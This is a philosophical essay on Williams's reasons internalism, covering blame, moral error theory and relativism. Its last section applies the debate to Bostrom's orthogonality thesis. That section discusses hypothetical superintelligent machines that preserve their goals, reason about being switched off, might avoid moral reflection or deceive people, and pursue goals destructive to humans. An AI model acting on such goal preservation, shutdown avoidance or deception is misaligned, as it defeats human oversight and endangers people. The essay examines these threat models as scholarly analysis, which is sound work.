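1. Anne finds out how he treats his wife and asks him furiously how he could do it. She implies that he had a reason not to.
2. This may have been false at the time, because he had no motive that led to treating his wife better.
3. But he wants people he respects to respect him, and Anne's anger shows him what she expects.
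4. He can now reason from his wish for her respect to treating his wife better. So he has an internal reason to do it, and what Anne implied has, in a way, become true.

Tsai adds a further stage. A man who behaves better because he wants his sister's good opinion has reached only what Tsai calls a moral second-best, but he may later come to care about his wife for her own sake. Similarly, parents threaten a small child with time-out for not sharing and hope that he will eventually share because it is fair.

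Williams had already written in 1985 that a fiction underlies blame. He thought that at its best the fiction continually recruits people into a community whose members deliberate together, and that at its worst it encourages them to mistake their own fear and resentment for "the voice of the Law".

But Anne's claim may not be a fiction. Her brother already wanted her respect before she said anything, and if asked, she would have said that she expected him to be kind to his wife. A sound deliberative route may therefore have led from his wish for her respect to being kind, even if he never thought of it. In that case he had an internal reason to be kind all along, just as a man asleep in a burning house has one to get out, and blaming him isn't puzzling. Blame creates a new reason only if it changes more than what he knows, for instance if he hadn't cared what Anne thought until he saw how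 angry she was.

Most blame is directed at people who already have the relevant motive. Tsai describes a man who values his colleagues' privacy but carelessly barges into an office without knocking. Blame reminds him of something he already treats as a reason. A man who cares about privacy but gives it too little weight, or doesn't see that it matters in this office, would need some convincing. Only a man who doesn't care about privacy at all has to be reached through some other concern, such as his wish for his colleagues' respect.

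The person doing the blaming often can't tell which of these men she is talking to. Williams thought this supported internalism, because internalism explains why the point of blame is so often obscure: we may be reminding a person of a reason he had or trying to give him one. He doubted that externalists could explain this, since on their view the husband had his reason whether or not anyone blamed him. But an externalist can also say that people blame each other from mixed and unclear motives, even when the person they blame clearly had a reason.

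If the husband cares neither about his wife nor about what Anne or anybody else thinks of him, he has no motive that blame could engage. Williams accepted that what he called focussed blame becomes less appropriate the closer someone is to this condition. So he thought it may be appropriate to blame a husband who respects his sister, but he would not say the same of one who respects nobody.

### Influence and desert

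Many philosophers object that this makes blame a way of influencing people, when blame should depend on what they deserve. Brink and Nelkin (2024) note that a person can be blameworthy even if blaming him would be counterproductive. If the husband treated his wife worse whenever he was criticized, Anne would be foolish to reproach him, but he would be no less to blame.

Gardner explains this by distinguishing blame from reproach, which is blame expressed to the person blamed. We can sensibly ask whether a reproach will do any good. But blame itself is an attitude, and we judge attitudes by whether they fit their objects, as when we admire what is admirable. A belief may keep someone awake at night, and this may be a reason for her to try to get rid of it, but it is not evidence that the belief is false. Likewise, the fact that blaming the husband is useless doesn't show that he is not blameworthy.

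Williams could reply that blame is apt if the person can respond to it, whether or not anyone is in a position to reproach him. The aptness of blame would then not depend on its results on a particular occasion. But blame would still not be about what the husband deserves for what he did to his wife, which is probably what most people who blame him have in mind.

On Williams's account, the husband also becomes a less suitable target for blame the more callous he is. This seems backwards, since he would escape his sister's blame by losing his last bit of respect for her. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* shaped much of the modern discussion of blame, observed that our resentment usually grows with the offender's indifference to the injury.

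Bagley defends Williams on this point by distinguishing between kinds of blame. Anne can call on her brother to recognise what he has done, which makes sense only if he might come to recognise it. She can also hold him in contempt and stop taking him personally, or express her outrage to other people. Bagley regards contempt as a more severe form of blame, and thinks it fits people whom nobody could reason with. So the hardened husband escapes only the kind of blame in which the blamer expects an answer from him. This makes Williams's view much less lenient than it sounds, though contempt and outrage then need some basis other than a reason he ignored.

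Another difficulty is that blame may give a person the wrong reason. Anne blames her brother because his wife is suffering, but the reason she gives him is that he will lose her respect. Bagley takes this objection from Pamela Hieronymi and illustrates it with a pupil who wears the school colours on match days because the star quarterback would otherwise despise him. The pupil does what the quarterback expects without seeing any point in it. Bagley adds that an apology can insult us if the offender regrets only that we minded, because the offender then treats our grounds for minding as irrelevant.

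Miranda Fricker, who also develops Williams's mechanism, suggests that the wish for respect is only a beginning. It may make the husband a little sorry, and so bring him closer to recognising the reason he had failed to appreciate. Bagley questions how blame could do this. If the husband could already have reached that reason by sound deliberation, Anne's blame merely gives him an incentive to think, as a promise of ice cream might. If he couldn't have, her blame changes him as a bump on the head might. Tsai argues that when the two people's values are far apart, effective blame comes close to manipulation or coercion.

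### Margaret's anger

Bagley tries to show how blame could appeal to the right reason without assuming that the person would have recognised it anyway. His main example comes from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox refuses to let his wife Margaret and her sister Helen spend Helen's last night in England in a house that belonged to his first wife, because Helen has had a lover, which he thinks shameful. Henry was himself unfaithful to his first wife, and Margaret has forgiven him. She seizes his hands and shouts that he must see the connection. He stammers that the cases are different, can't say how, and then accuses her of blackmail. Margaret lets go of him and walks out. She is no longer angry when she later tells him she is leaving him.

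It is hard to explain why Margaret should be angry with Henry in particular. If sound deliberation would have led him to agree with her, he has made a mistake, and she could simply help him correct it. If no deliberation would lead him to agree, shouting at him is futile, and she might as well leave.

Bagley answers that before Henry speaks, no fact settles which way sound deliberation would take him. It could go either way, just as it could make Ruth want to live by the sea or stop wanting to. Henry values authority and respectability, but also his family and being humane, and nothing about him settles how these should combine in a case like Helen's. Bagley compares this with the word "bald". On any reasonable definition, Picard of *Star Trek* is bald and Kirk is not, but for a man with thinning hair the answer depends on the definition. In the same way, how strong a reason Henry has to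 let Helen stay depends on how he makes his vague values precise.

People rarely do this in advance. They respond to a situation and then work out what their response commits them to. Henry had just quarrelled with his driver and was probably hungry. If the evening light had fallen differently on Margaret and made him really look at her, he might have given in, and that would have been equally true to his values.

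Margaret's anger forces him to commit himself. She cares about his answer because a sound deliberative route leads from his values to agreeing with her, and on Bagley's view she is hostile because other routes lead elsewhere. Once he answers, his values become definite and she has nothing left to be angry about. Williams made a similar point when he said that in blaming someone, we may hope he would reach a different conclusion if he deliberated again with our blame in mind.

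This avoids the problem of the quarterback. Margaret tells Henry not to repent, since men like him use repentance to hide behind, and wants him only to admit that he has done what Helen did. If he had given in, his reason could have been that he was being unfair to Helen.

Bagley may not need to say that it is indeterminate whether Henry has a reason at all. Williams's 2001 formulation requires only one sound route, and Henry has one, so he meets Williams's condition for having a reason to let Helen stay. Bagley's argument leaves open how much weight this reason has. That may be enough to explain Margaret's anger, but it makes Henry a much easier case than the cruel husband. Bagley's account covers the husband only if his values are vague too. This may well be true of a man who maltreats his wife but prides himself on being a good father, but the man Williams described has no route to treating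 her better, so the account does not cover him.

In *Addressed Blame and Hostility*, De Mesel (2020) objects that uncertainty about someone's values does not justify hostility. He is ready to oppose you if you hurt his daughter, and he can't rule out that you will, but this gives him no reason to be hostile to you now. If Henry's values might still turn out to be decent, Margaret has as much reason to be patient as to be angry.

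De Mesel also thinks Bagley has misdescribed her. She calls Henry stupid, hypocritical and cruel, and people rarely raise an open question that way. In De Mesel's view, she believes that his values make their marriage impossible, but she isn't yet certain. She accuses him but gives him a chance to contest the accusation. She is hostile because of what she believes, and she still cares what he says because she might be wrong.

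This fits the scene better, but it brings back the original problem. According to De Mesel, Margaret believes that Henry has no sound deliberative route to recognising what he has done. If internalism is true, she must also believe that he had no reason to act differently, yet she still blames him. De Mesel says her hostility is fitting because Henry has refused to see the connection and is partly responsible for his own values. He may be right, but then blame can be apt even when the person blamed has not ignored a reason.

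### Blame without an ignored reason

A suggestion by Nomy Arpaly (2003) supports the same conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions it in reply to people who use blame to argue for external reasons. It starts from the observation that we don't usually blame people just for failing to do what they have reason to do. If Ruth never gets round to booking her ticket to Lisbon, we may pity her or find her exasperating, but we don't resent her. So blame must require something besides an ignored reason, and once we know what that is, we may not need the ignored reason to explain blame.

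On Arpaly's suggestion, an act is blameworthy if it stems from a character that lacks certain concerns. A falling tree and a tiger have no character of the relevant kind, and when a careful driver hits a child who runs into the road, the accident doesn't stem from his. The husband's cruelty does stem from his lack of concern for his wife. His indifference no longer protects him from blame, because it is what we blame him for. This seems to me<br>

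## From internal reasons to the claim that morality is an error

Even if we can blame the robber without supposing that he ignored a reason, we will still want to say that he acted wrongly. Many philosophers think this implies that he had a reason not to commit the robbery. If they are right, Williams's theory conflicts with something more basic than blame. The conflict is between three claims.

1. If an act is wrong for someone, she has a reason not to do it.
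2. Some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever she cares about.
3. A person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what she already cares about.

Claim 1 is moral rationalism and claim 3 is reasons internalism. We rely on claim 2 whenever we refuse to accept a cruel man's enjoyment of cruelty as an excuse.

Each of these claims is plausible, but they can't all be true. Claim 2 implies that it is wrong for the robber to terrify the bank clerk, even though he cares only about his own comfort. By claim 1, he therefore has a reason not to do it. But no sound deliberation would lead him from his love of comfort to sparing her, so by claim 3 he has no such reason. It doesn't matter how rare such robbers are, because claim 2 applies to everyone.

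Parfit and McDowell would give up claim 3. Among philosophers who keep it, as Brunero notes in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, some have used internalism to argue that moral claims are false, some that they are only relatively true, and some that wrongness doesn't always provide reasons.

### Tapu and phlogiston

Moral error theory is the view that people who make moral claims are trying to state truths and systematically fail. Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, introduces it with two older ideas. The Polynesian word "tapu", from which English gets "taboo", referred to a kind of pollution that objects could carry, that spread by touch and that could be washed off. A European explorer might have noticed that the islanders agreed about which things were tapu and still have thought that nothing was. If he believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning objects were supposed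 to release, he was making the same kind of mistake himself. Chemists could point to any flame as an example of phlogiston escaping, even though phlogiston did not exist.

An error theorist first works out what people commit themselves to when they use a word, then checks whether anything in the world fits. Joyce considers only non-negotiable commitments, and he suggests a test for them. Suppose we meet people with a word that we are tempted to translate as "wrong". They apply it to theft and murder, but they add that a thief who doesn't care about his victims has no reason to avoid what the word describes. If we would then decide that their word doesn't mean "wrong", the commitment to reasons is non-negotiable, as Joyce thinks it is.

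J. L. Mackie gave the best-known version of the argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). On Joyce's account, Mackie thought that a good thing is one that satisfies some requirement. A good chess move satisfies a requirement that the players have because they want to win. But when people call an act morally good, they mean that it satisfies a requirement that exists even though nobody made it. Mackie thought that the universe contains no such requirements.

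Joyce tries to say more exactly what is missing. He first considers the idea that moral judgments necessarily motivate whoever makes them, which is close to judgment internalism. He thinks this idea is false, since a person could do something vile precisely because he judges it to be wrong, as the narrator of an Edgar Allan Poe story does when he harms his cat. But he doubts that ordinary moral talk depends on the idea, so its falsity would not show that moral talk is mistaken. He finds a better candidate in claims 1 and 2, which together imply that some acts give everyone a reason not to do them.

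Many rules apply to people regardless of what they want. Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, points out that Mackie and Joyce accept most such rules. Mackie discusses the rules of chess, and Joyce those of gladiatorial combat. If the combat rules forbid throwing sand, a captive who throws sand to save his life has broken them, even if he never agreed to fight. Joyce calls such demands weak categorical imperatives. Nobody thinks the captive must have a genuine reason to obey, but people do think a robber must have a genuine reason to obey moral demands. Moral demands are therefore meant to be strong categorical imperatives, and Joyce believes there are none.

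### Where ideal deliberation starts

Joyce needed to argue that reasons vary with people's motives, because if Smith (1994) had been right that ideal deliberation would lead everyone to the same desires, claim 3 would have been compatible with the other two.

Joyce rejects this prediction because an ideal self starts with the actual person's attitudes and dispositions, which information and clear thinking can then change. Suppose Ruth and the robber both knew everything about how frightened people feel. Ruth wants to help her patients, so she would use this knowledge to reassure the nervous ones. The robber might use it to choose a bank with a more timid clerk. Both would have improved by the same standard, but they would be no closer to agreeing about how to treat the clerk.

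This doesn't prove that they would never agree. According to a review of *The Myth of Morality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Joyce's discussion of Smith ends by putting the burden of proof on those who expect convergence. That seems fair, and Joyce also has the easier task, since one possible person who stays indifferent would show that the reasons are not universal.

On Joyce's view, moral claims are false even when they are about decent people. If Ruth lies to a patient, she has a reason not to, because she cares about him. But calling her lie wrong implies that she would have had a reason not to tell it even if she had cared about nobody, and Joyce holds that this is false. Similarly, a burning log really is burning, but it isn't releasing phlogiston. Joyce is not recommending lies or robbery. Someone who says that nothing is wrong, in the sense in which nothing is tapu, can dislike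 cruelty as much as anyone and have excellent reasons to prevent it.

The argument is only as strong as the case for claim 3. According to the same review, Joyce defends that claim with the Humean theory of motivation, which is not enough to support it. Williams's critics have made the same objection.

The argument may also apply beyond morality. Tom's dentist tells him that he has a reason to take the antibiotics, and she would probably say so whether or not he cared about being in agony on Saturday. If moral talk is mistaken because it implies reasons that hold regardless of what people care about, much talk about health seems to be mistaken too. An error theorist could accept this. Alternatively, he could reply that medical advice can do without a belief in such reasons, but then he needs to explain why morality can't.

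### Acting on a useful fiction

Joyce recommends fictionalism, on which people keep thinking and talking in moral terms without believing moral claims, much as a film can absorb us although we know it is made up. If Ruth is tempted to take money from the depot, the thought that stealing is simply wrong may stop her more reliably than a calculation of her long-term interests.

The review compares this with a smoker who pictures a blackened lung to resist a cigarette. The picture works because he believes that smoking may kill him. Thinking of smoking as illegal would not help him if he knew that it wasn't. Morris (2025) raises a similar worry in *Morality*, a review of Joyce's later book *Morality: From Error to Fiction*. Joyce wants moral rules to end deliberation without further questions, but he also wants people to revise them when they stop being useful. Anyone who remembers that the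 rules are there because they are useful will probably start questioning them again.

Morris also doubts that moral thinking does more good than harm. He cites a study of 33 nations by Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee. Seven of the ten countries that most emphasised morality had above-average approval of violence, while eight of the ten that emphasised morality least had below-average approval. Correlations between countries can't show that morality causes violence, but fictionalists need some evidence that the fiction is worth keeping.

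### Harman, Foot and Schroeder

Gilbert Harman avoided the error by giving up claim 2. In his 1975 paper *Moral Relativism Defended*, he argued that when we say it was wrong *of someone* to do something, we imply that he had a reason not to, and that this reason comes from motives he shares with us. Harman imagined an employee of Murder, Incorporated who was brought up to respect the members of his criminal "family" and to despise everyone else. His next job is to kill a bank manager, and our moral arguments would only amuse him. Harman thought it would be a misuse of language to say that it was wrong of this man to kill the manager, though we could still call him a criminal and an enemy and send the police after him.

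Harman's view lets many moral claims be true, because most people share the relevant motives. But it doesn't let us say that people who lack them act wrongly, and these are the people who seem to deserve the word "wrong" most. Harman could reply that we can still use many other harsh words for them. Yet most of us would expect a man to do more wrong, not less, as he came to care about fewer people.

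Philippa Foot gave up claim 1 instead. In 1972 she compared morality with etiquette, whose rules apply even to people who think them silly. Someone who ignores them is still rude but may have no reason to care. Likewise, the robber would act wrongly even if he had no reason to act otherwise. Finlay notes that Foot made an exception for prudence and later disowned the view. Her view fits what we say about the robber better than Harman's does, but it gives morality no more authority over him than table manners have. Foot thought this was less alarming than it sounds, because people can serve justice as volunteers rather than conscripts.

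Mark Schroeder, who devised the example of Ronnie and the party, tries to keep all three claims, if the third is only that reasons depend on desires. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) he argues that moral reasons are so heavily overdetermined that almost any desire will support them in some way. Even the robber's desire for comfort would then give him some reason to spare the clerk. But if such slight connections are enough, people have reasons to do almost anything. Schroeder accepts that you have a reason to eat your car, because it contains iron you need, though the reason is far too weak to be worth mentioning. He therefore has to explain why the robber's reason isn't equally weak. He denies that a reason's weight depends on the strength of the desire behind it, so the weight must come from something else. An externalist will suspect that this other source could supply the reason without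 the desire.

### Reasons relative to an end

Finlay's own position, in *The Reasons That Matter*, lies between Williams's and Parfit's. On this view, Tom has a reason to take his tablets, relative to the end of comfort, whether or not he cares about comfort. Every reason is relative to some end, so there are reasons of chess, medicine, revenge and morality, and people usually rely on the context of the conversation to show which kind they mean.

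In one of Finlay's examples, Ann is playing chess against Ben, and Clara whispers that she should make a hopeless move. When Ann asks for a reason, Clara says that Ben is a bad loser and may turn violent. Ann accepts this, although they had only been discussing how to win. If they had been discussing how to keep Ben calm, and Clara had defended a move by saying that it would save the queen, Ann could have replied that this was no reason at all. Externalists may think that safety gives people real reasons and that chess does not. Finlay says the two cases differ because Ann cares more about her safety than about the game. A sufficiently fanatical player would react the other way.

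On this theory, the clerk's terror is a reason for the robber to stop, relative to the end of protecting people, even if he doesn't share that end. Finlay can therefore accept claims 1 and 2. He rejects claim 3, but keeps a weaker version of it, that a reason *matters* to someone only if it is connected with what that person cares about. The robber's moral reasons don't matter to him, but we are right to call them important because they matter to us. Finlay compares the robber to a friend who no longer cares what happens to himself, and whose reasons to look after himself may matter a great deal to us but not at all to him.

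Finlay's theory implies that a great many claims about reasons are true. A referee objected that if two sadists agree that Hitler had a reason to order the Holocaust because it caused so much pain, Finlay has to say they are right. Finlay answers that we can't report what they said by repeating their words, just as we can't report someone's statement about himself by repeating the word "I". We would have to say instead that the Holocaust served the end of causing suffering, which is true. If we said without qualification that Hitler had a reason, we would suggest that we accepted the sadists' end.

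This answer is ingenious, but many people will still feel that the sadists are wrong about reasons as well as about what to aim at. They may also want it to be true that the robber is ignoring something that matters for *him*. Finlay thinks such people are hoping, futilely, to show that every villain has overlooked an important truth.

Joyce could reply that Finlay has described a useful practice that isn't morality, because most people who call an act wrong mean to share that hope. Finlay argues in his 2008 paper that even if they do, their moral claims may be true. For centuries nearly everyone wrongly took water to be an element, but not everything they said about water was false. The question is whether wrongness is more like water or like phlogiston, which does not exist. Joyce thinks people have long known about relative values and have overwhelmingly refused to count moral values among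 them. Finlay doubts that the refusal is so general, since relativism is common among undergraduates. He also doubts that it is always sincere, because speaking in absolute terms is a good way to influence people.

### What Williams kept

Williams agreed with Mackie and Joyce that nobody has reasons of the kind that claims 1 and 2 require, and he also thought that many people believe otherwise. *A Shelter from Luck* (Queloz 2022) explains Williams's attack on what he called the morality system. In this outlook, which is purest in Kant, moral obligations are inescapable and outrank everything else, and moral worth depends only on what is entirely within a person's control. Queloz thinks the outlook appeals to us because it seems to offer a kind of value that bad luck can't affect. Williams called it a "powerful misconception of life" and thought it was part of how almost all of us think.

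Williams did not conclude that obligation itself is a mistake. People everywhere need to be able to count on not being killed, assaulted or robbed. Williams thought obligations meet this need by giving certain considerations a high priority when people deliberate. Queloz compares obligations to the flag that marks an email as urgent. Emergencies can create obligations too. If the person next to you has a stroke, you have to help because you are there. None of this requires a reason that binds people regardless of what they care about.

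Queloz explains why the failure of the morality system need not leave us without values. Someone who gives up God and concludes, like Ivan Karamazov, that everything is permitted still believes that only God could have forbidden anything. A person who gives up categorical reasons and decides that no value is real makes the same kind of mistake, because she still accepts the system's standard for what a real value would be. The review of Joyce's first book recommends a similar response to readers convinced by his argument. Phlogiston was only supposed to explain things like burning, so chemists had no reason to keep it once they had a better explanation. But people value fairness, decency and respect for many reasons, and they can go on doing so after they stop believing that everyone must.

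This seems stable for Ruth. She cares about her patients, not about satisfying a desire of hers, so she has a reason now not to let herself become indifferent to them, even if she would have no reason to help them once she stopped caring. Unlike Joyce's fictionalist, she can act on her values without setting aside her philosophy.

The robber is a harder case for Williams, although Williams can still call him cruel and approve of stopping him. The clerk probably thinks the robber himself has a reason to put down the gun, and Williams has to say she is mistaken. He therefore holds an error theory about one thing people commonly believe when they condemn someone. Unlike Joyce, he thinks the rest of ethical life can do without that belief.

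Some interpreters think Mackie's view was closer to this than his reputation suggests. In *Not Just Errors*, Moberger reads him as holding that only some moral judgments involve a commitment to objective values. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* goes further and argues that Mackie believed people create moral values out of their own concerns, as the subtitle of his book suggests.

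## Internal and external reasons in the debate over the orthogonality thesis

People like the bank robber, who cares only about his own comfort, are rare because nearly everyone wants some affection or respect from others, but a machine need not want either. If engineers built a system far more intelligent than any human, and its only goal was to make paperclips, we would want to know whether its intelligence would eventually lead it to care about anything else.

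Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Bostrom's examples are counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind might not have room for very complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

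It is not obvious what it means for a machine to have a goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at the institute, uses a rough test in which a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, then making ice cream is one of its goals, even if it feels nothing about ice cream.

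Bostrom warns against assuming that a machine would share our concerns. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have treated sex appeal as a property of the woman that would affect any creature that looked at her. Someone who thinks that human suffering must matter to every intelligent being may be making a similar mistake. An externalist will answer that suffering, unlike sex appeal, does give everyone reasons. But even if she is right, it doesn't follow that every intelligent being would respond to those reasons.

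### Why the thesis does not depend on Hume

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means to ends. This is narrower than sound deliberation as Williams understood it, which also includes imagining outcomes and working out what a vague aim amounts to. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page last updated in 2025, illustrates how little this skill depends on the goal it serves. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, even though we don't care about paperclips. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips for their own sake could presumably do the same reasoning.

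The Humean theory of motivation, on which belief alone never moves anyone to act, would support the orthogonality thesis against the objection that a very intelligent machine would acquire true beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would change what it wanted. If the theory is true, the beliefs could not do this by themselves. But Bostrom does not rely on the theory, and he gives three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

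1. Beliefs about what is good might motivate the machine, but its standing desire for paperclips might be strong enough to override them.
2. The machine might be as intelligent as you like without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate on their own.
3. Engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, but which is still extremely good at achieving a goal.

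Bostrom needs only one of these three possibilities to hold. The first is familiar from human life, since a smoker who believes she ought to stop may feel some pull to stop and still light a cigarette. The second relies on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence, because planning well does not obviously require any beliefs about what is good. The third is harder to assess, since nobody knows how alien a capable system could be.

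Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction and planning also lets him answer the objection from Parfit's irrational agents. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays may well be irrational, but he can predict and plan as well as anyone, so he is not unintelligent. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, Bostrom says a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. He prefers the narrow definition because he wants to predict what machines would do, and a machine that is not rational in some richer sense could still be very powerful.

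Bostrom does not take sides between Williams and Parfit. Parfit could accept the orthogonality thesis because he never thought that a reason must be able to influence the person who has it, and he would presumably have said the same about a machine.

### What an opponent has to show

An opponent of the thesis might say that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would eventually see that paperclips are not worth a human life and stop. She needs four linked claims to establish this.

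1. Existence: some reasons bind every agent, whatever its goals.
2. Recognition: a superintelligence would recognise these reasons.
3. Motivation: recognising them would motivate it to act on them.
4. Priority: this motive would prevail over its other motives.

Bostrom claims only that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser *could* exist, so to refute him she must show that these claims hold for every possible superintelligence. If she just wants to reassure us, they need to hold only for the machines people are likely to build.

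The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) gives a similar list in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, and calls it the Moral Realism Tall Order. It combines moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, with a form of cognitivism on which any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and a form of internalism on which any such agent who knows them will necessarily act on them. (Philosophers usually use "cognitivism" for the much weaker view that moral statements can be true or false.) His cognitivism corresponds to recognition, and his internalism covers both motivation and priority.

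His realism, however, is weaker than the existence claim. Even if there are objective truths about what is wrong, some agents could have no reason to act on them. Philippa Foot similarly once thought that moral rules apply even to people who have no reason to follow them. An opponent of orthogonality therefore needs moral rationalism as well as realism.

Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true but thinks we should give it some probability, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it. Even if it is true, we might not be safe. He discusses a possibility from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that the true morality tells everyone to maximise pleasure minus suffering. A machine that acted on this might convert all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would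 leave the Milky Way for us.

### Two internalisms that pull in opposite directions

In this debate, "moral internalism" usually means judgment internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Opponents of orthogonality use it to support the motivation claim. Williams's reasons internalism would instead undermine their existence claim, because it implies that no reason binds an agent regardless of what that agent cares about. A reader who confuses the two could easily conclude that Williams's view supports those who expect a superintelligence to be moral.

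A reasons internalist could accept the existence claim if Korsgaard were right that rationality itself requires certain motives. Every rational agent would then have moral reasons, and Williams could call them internal. But an opponent of the orthogonality thesis would still need to show that a machine that is merely good at planning is rational in Korsgaard's sense.

Reasons internalism does not prove the orthogonality thesis either. On Williams's view, a machine might falsely believe that it had a reason to spare people, and if judgment internalism is true, that belief would still motivate it to spare them. Nobody could count on this, though, since an intelligent machine is supposed to avoid false beliefs.

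In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung, a philosopher at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, cites figures from the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers to show how many experts hold the relevant views.

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Share of metaethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Are there objective moral truths? | moral realism | 65.35% |
| | moral anti-realism | 25.88% |
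| | other | 11.40% |
| Do moral judgments necessarily motivate? | internalism | 41.18% |
| | externalism | 44.80% |
| | other | 16.74% |

If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would accept both realism and internalism. Dung thinks moral realists are more likely than others to be externalists about motivation, so the real share is probably lower. Many internalists also hold only the weaker view that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh the moral one. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might outweigh any moral motive it had.

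Dung takes his definition of internalism from a standard reference work. The definition leaves open whether someone who makes a moral judgment is motivated to act or merely has a reason to act. He rightly concentrates on motivation, because a machine that had a reason to spare us but no motivation to act on it would be as dangerous as one that had no reason at all.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

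Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual argument for existential risk from AI, the risk that it will lead to human extinction, depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon accept both premises when each is read charitably. But they think that the first is then about general intelligence, the kind people have, and the second about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow.

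We could try to use "intelligence" in one sense throughout. Müller and Cannon ask why, if both premises are about general intelligence, a machine that surpasses us at nearly everything could not reflect on its goals, as we do. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that the point of the game is for them both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the machine may be harmless. Programs already play Go better than any human but threaten nobody, because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider its electricity supply and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon imagine an improved program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never thinks that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They find it arbitrary to suppose that a program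 would have the first thought but not the second.

Their argument defends the recognition claim. Häggström replies that when it describes a thought as accessible to the program, it confuses being able to consider the thought with concluding that it is true. A superintelligent program could certainly consider whether keeping promises is better, but it might not conclude that it is. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, for example, because that is false.

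Häggström applies this to another of their examples, the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer victories at Go, the thought is false, and an intelligent program would reject it. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the program could see that the thought is true without changing what it does, because it cares about Go.

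Parfit would say that this leaves out the sense of "bad" that matters, in which killing everyone is bad whatever the program cares about. Häggström admits that he may be assuming a kind of subjectivism, so he goes on to discuss moral realism. His reply shows that general intelligence does not lead to moral concern by itself, but it leaves open whether there are reasons for the program to recognise.

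Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument for existential risk. Its defenders could say that no goal is better than any other, which denies the existence claim, or that a machine could have moral insight without being motivated by it, which denies the motivation claim. Müller and Cannon object that defenders would have to argue for the lack of motivation, and that if this argument succeeded, the orthogonality thesis would become unnecessary. The first objection is fair. The second is less convincing, because insight without motivation is one way the thesis could be true.

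### Why a machine might keep its goal

Even if a paperclip maximiser could reflect on its goal, it might have no motive to change it. Häggström describes what would happen if someone got it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To compare the two, the machine needs a standard, and since it has not yet changed its goal, its standard is still the number of paperclips. It would therefore choose the goal that leads to more paperclips, which in most situations is the one it already has. Bostrom calls this motive to keep a final goal "goal-content integrity" and thinks that agents with almost any final goal would have it.

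He describes some exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments so that others would trust it enough to make deals. It might already have a goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. Or it might drop part of a complicated goal that took a lot of storage and rarely made a difference. Häggström adds a case in which a more powerful machine orders the paperclip maximiser to start caring about ecosystems. The other machine will smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses, but will give it a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

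In all these cases the machine starts from something it already wants, as people do when they deliberate in Williams's sense. The argument for goal stability closely resembles Williams's argument that Owen Wingrave has no motive from which he could reason his way into the army, and we can object to it in the same way. Williams's critics said he had assumed that correct deliberation must start from an existing motive. Dung reports a similar assumption among defenders of orthogonality, who reason that a superintelligence can be motivated only by what contributes to its existing goals.

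The biologist Patrik Lindenfors put a version of this objection to Häggström, asking why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would have been something like maximising paperclips until it found a worthier goal all along, rather than simply maximising them. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal such as maximising paperclips, and the Tall Order would imply that it can't.

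Goal stability is also an obstacle mainly to revisions that the machine *chooses*. When Ruth learned that extra shifts would not increase her pension, she lost her desire for them without deciding to. If recognising a reason motivates an agent directly, as the motivation claim implies, a machine's goals might change similarly, whether or not the change led to more paperclips. A cautious machine could try to avoid moral reflection, and Dung suggests that a superintelligence might not want to reflect on its final goals. But the machine would have to foresee the danger before it understood the arguments, and if it needed to negotiate with people or deceive them, it would probably have to learn a lot about their morality. So the argument for goal stability is strong only if the motivation claim is already doubtful.

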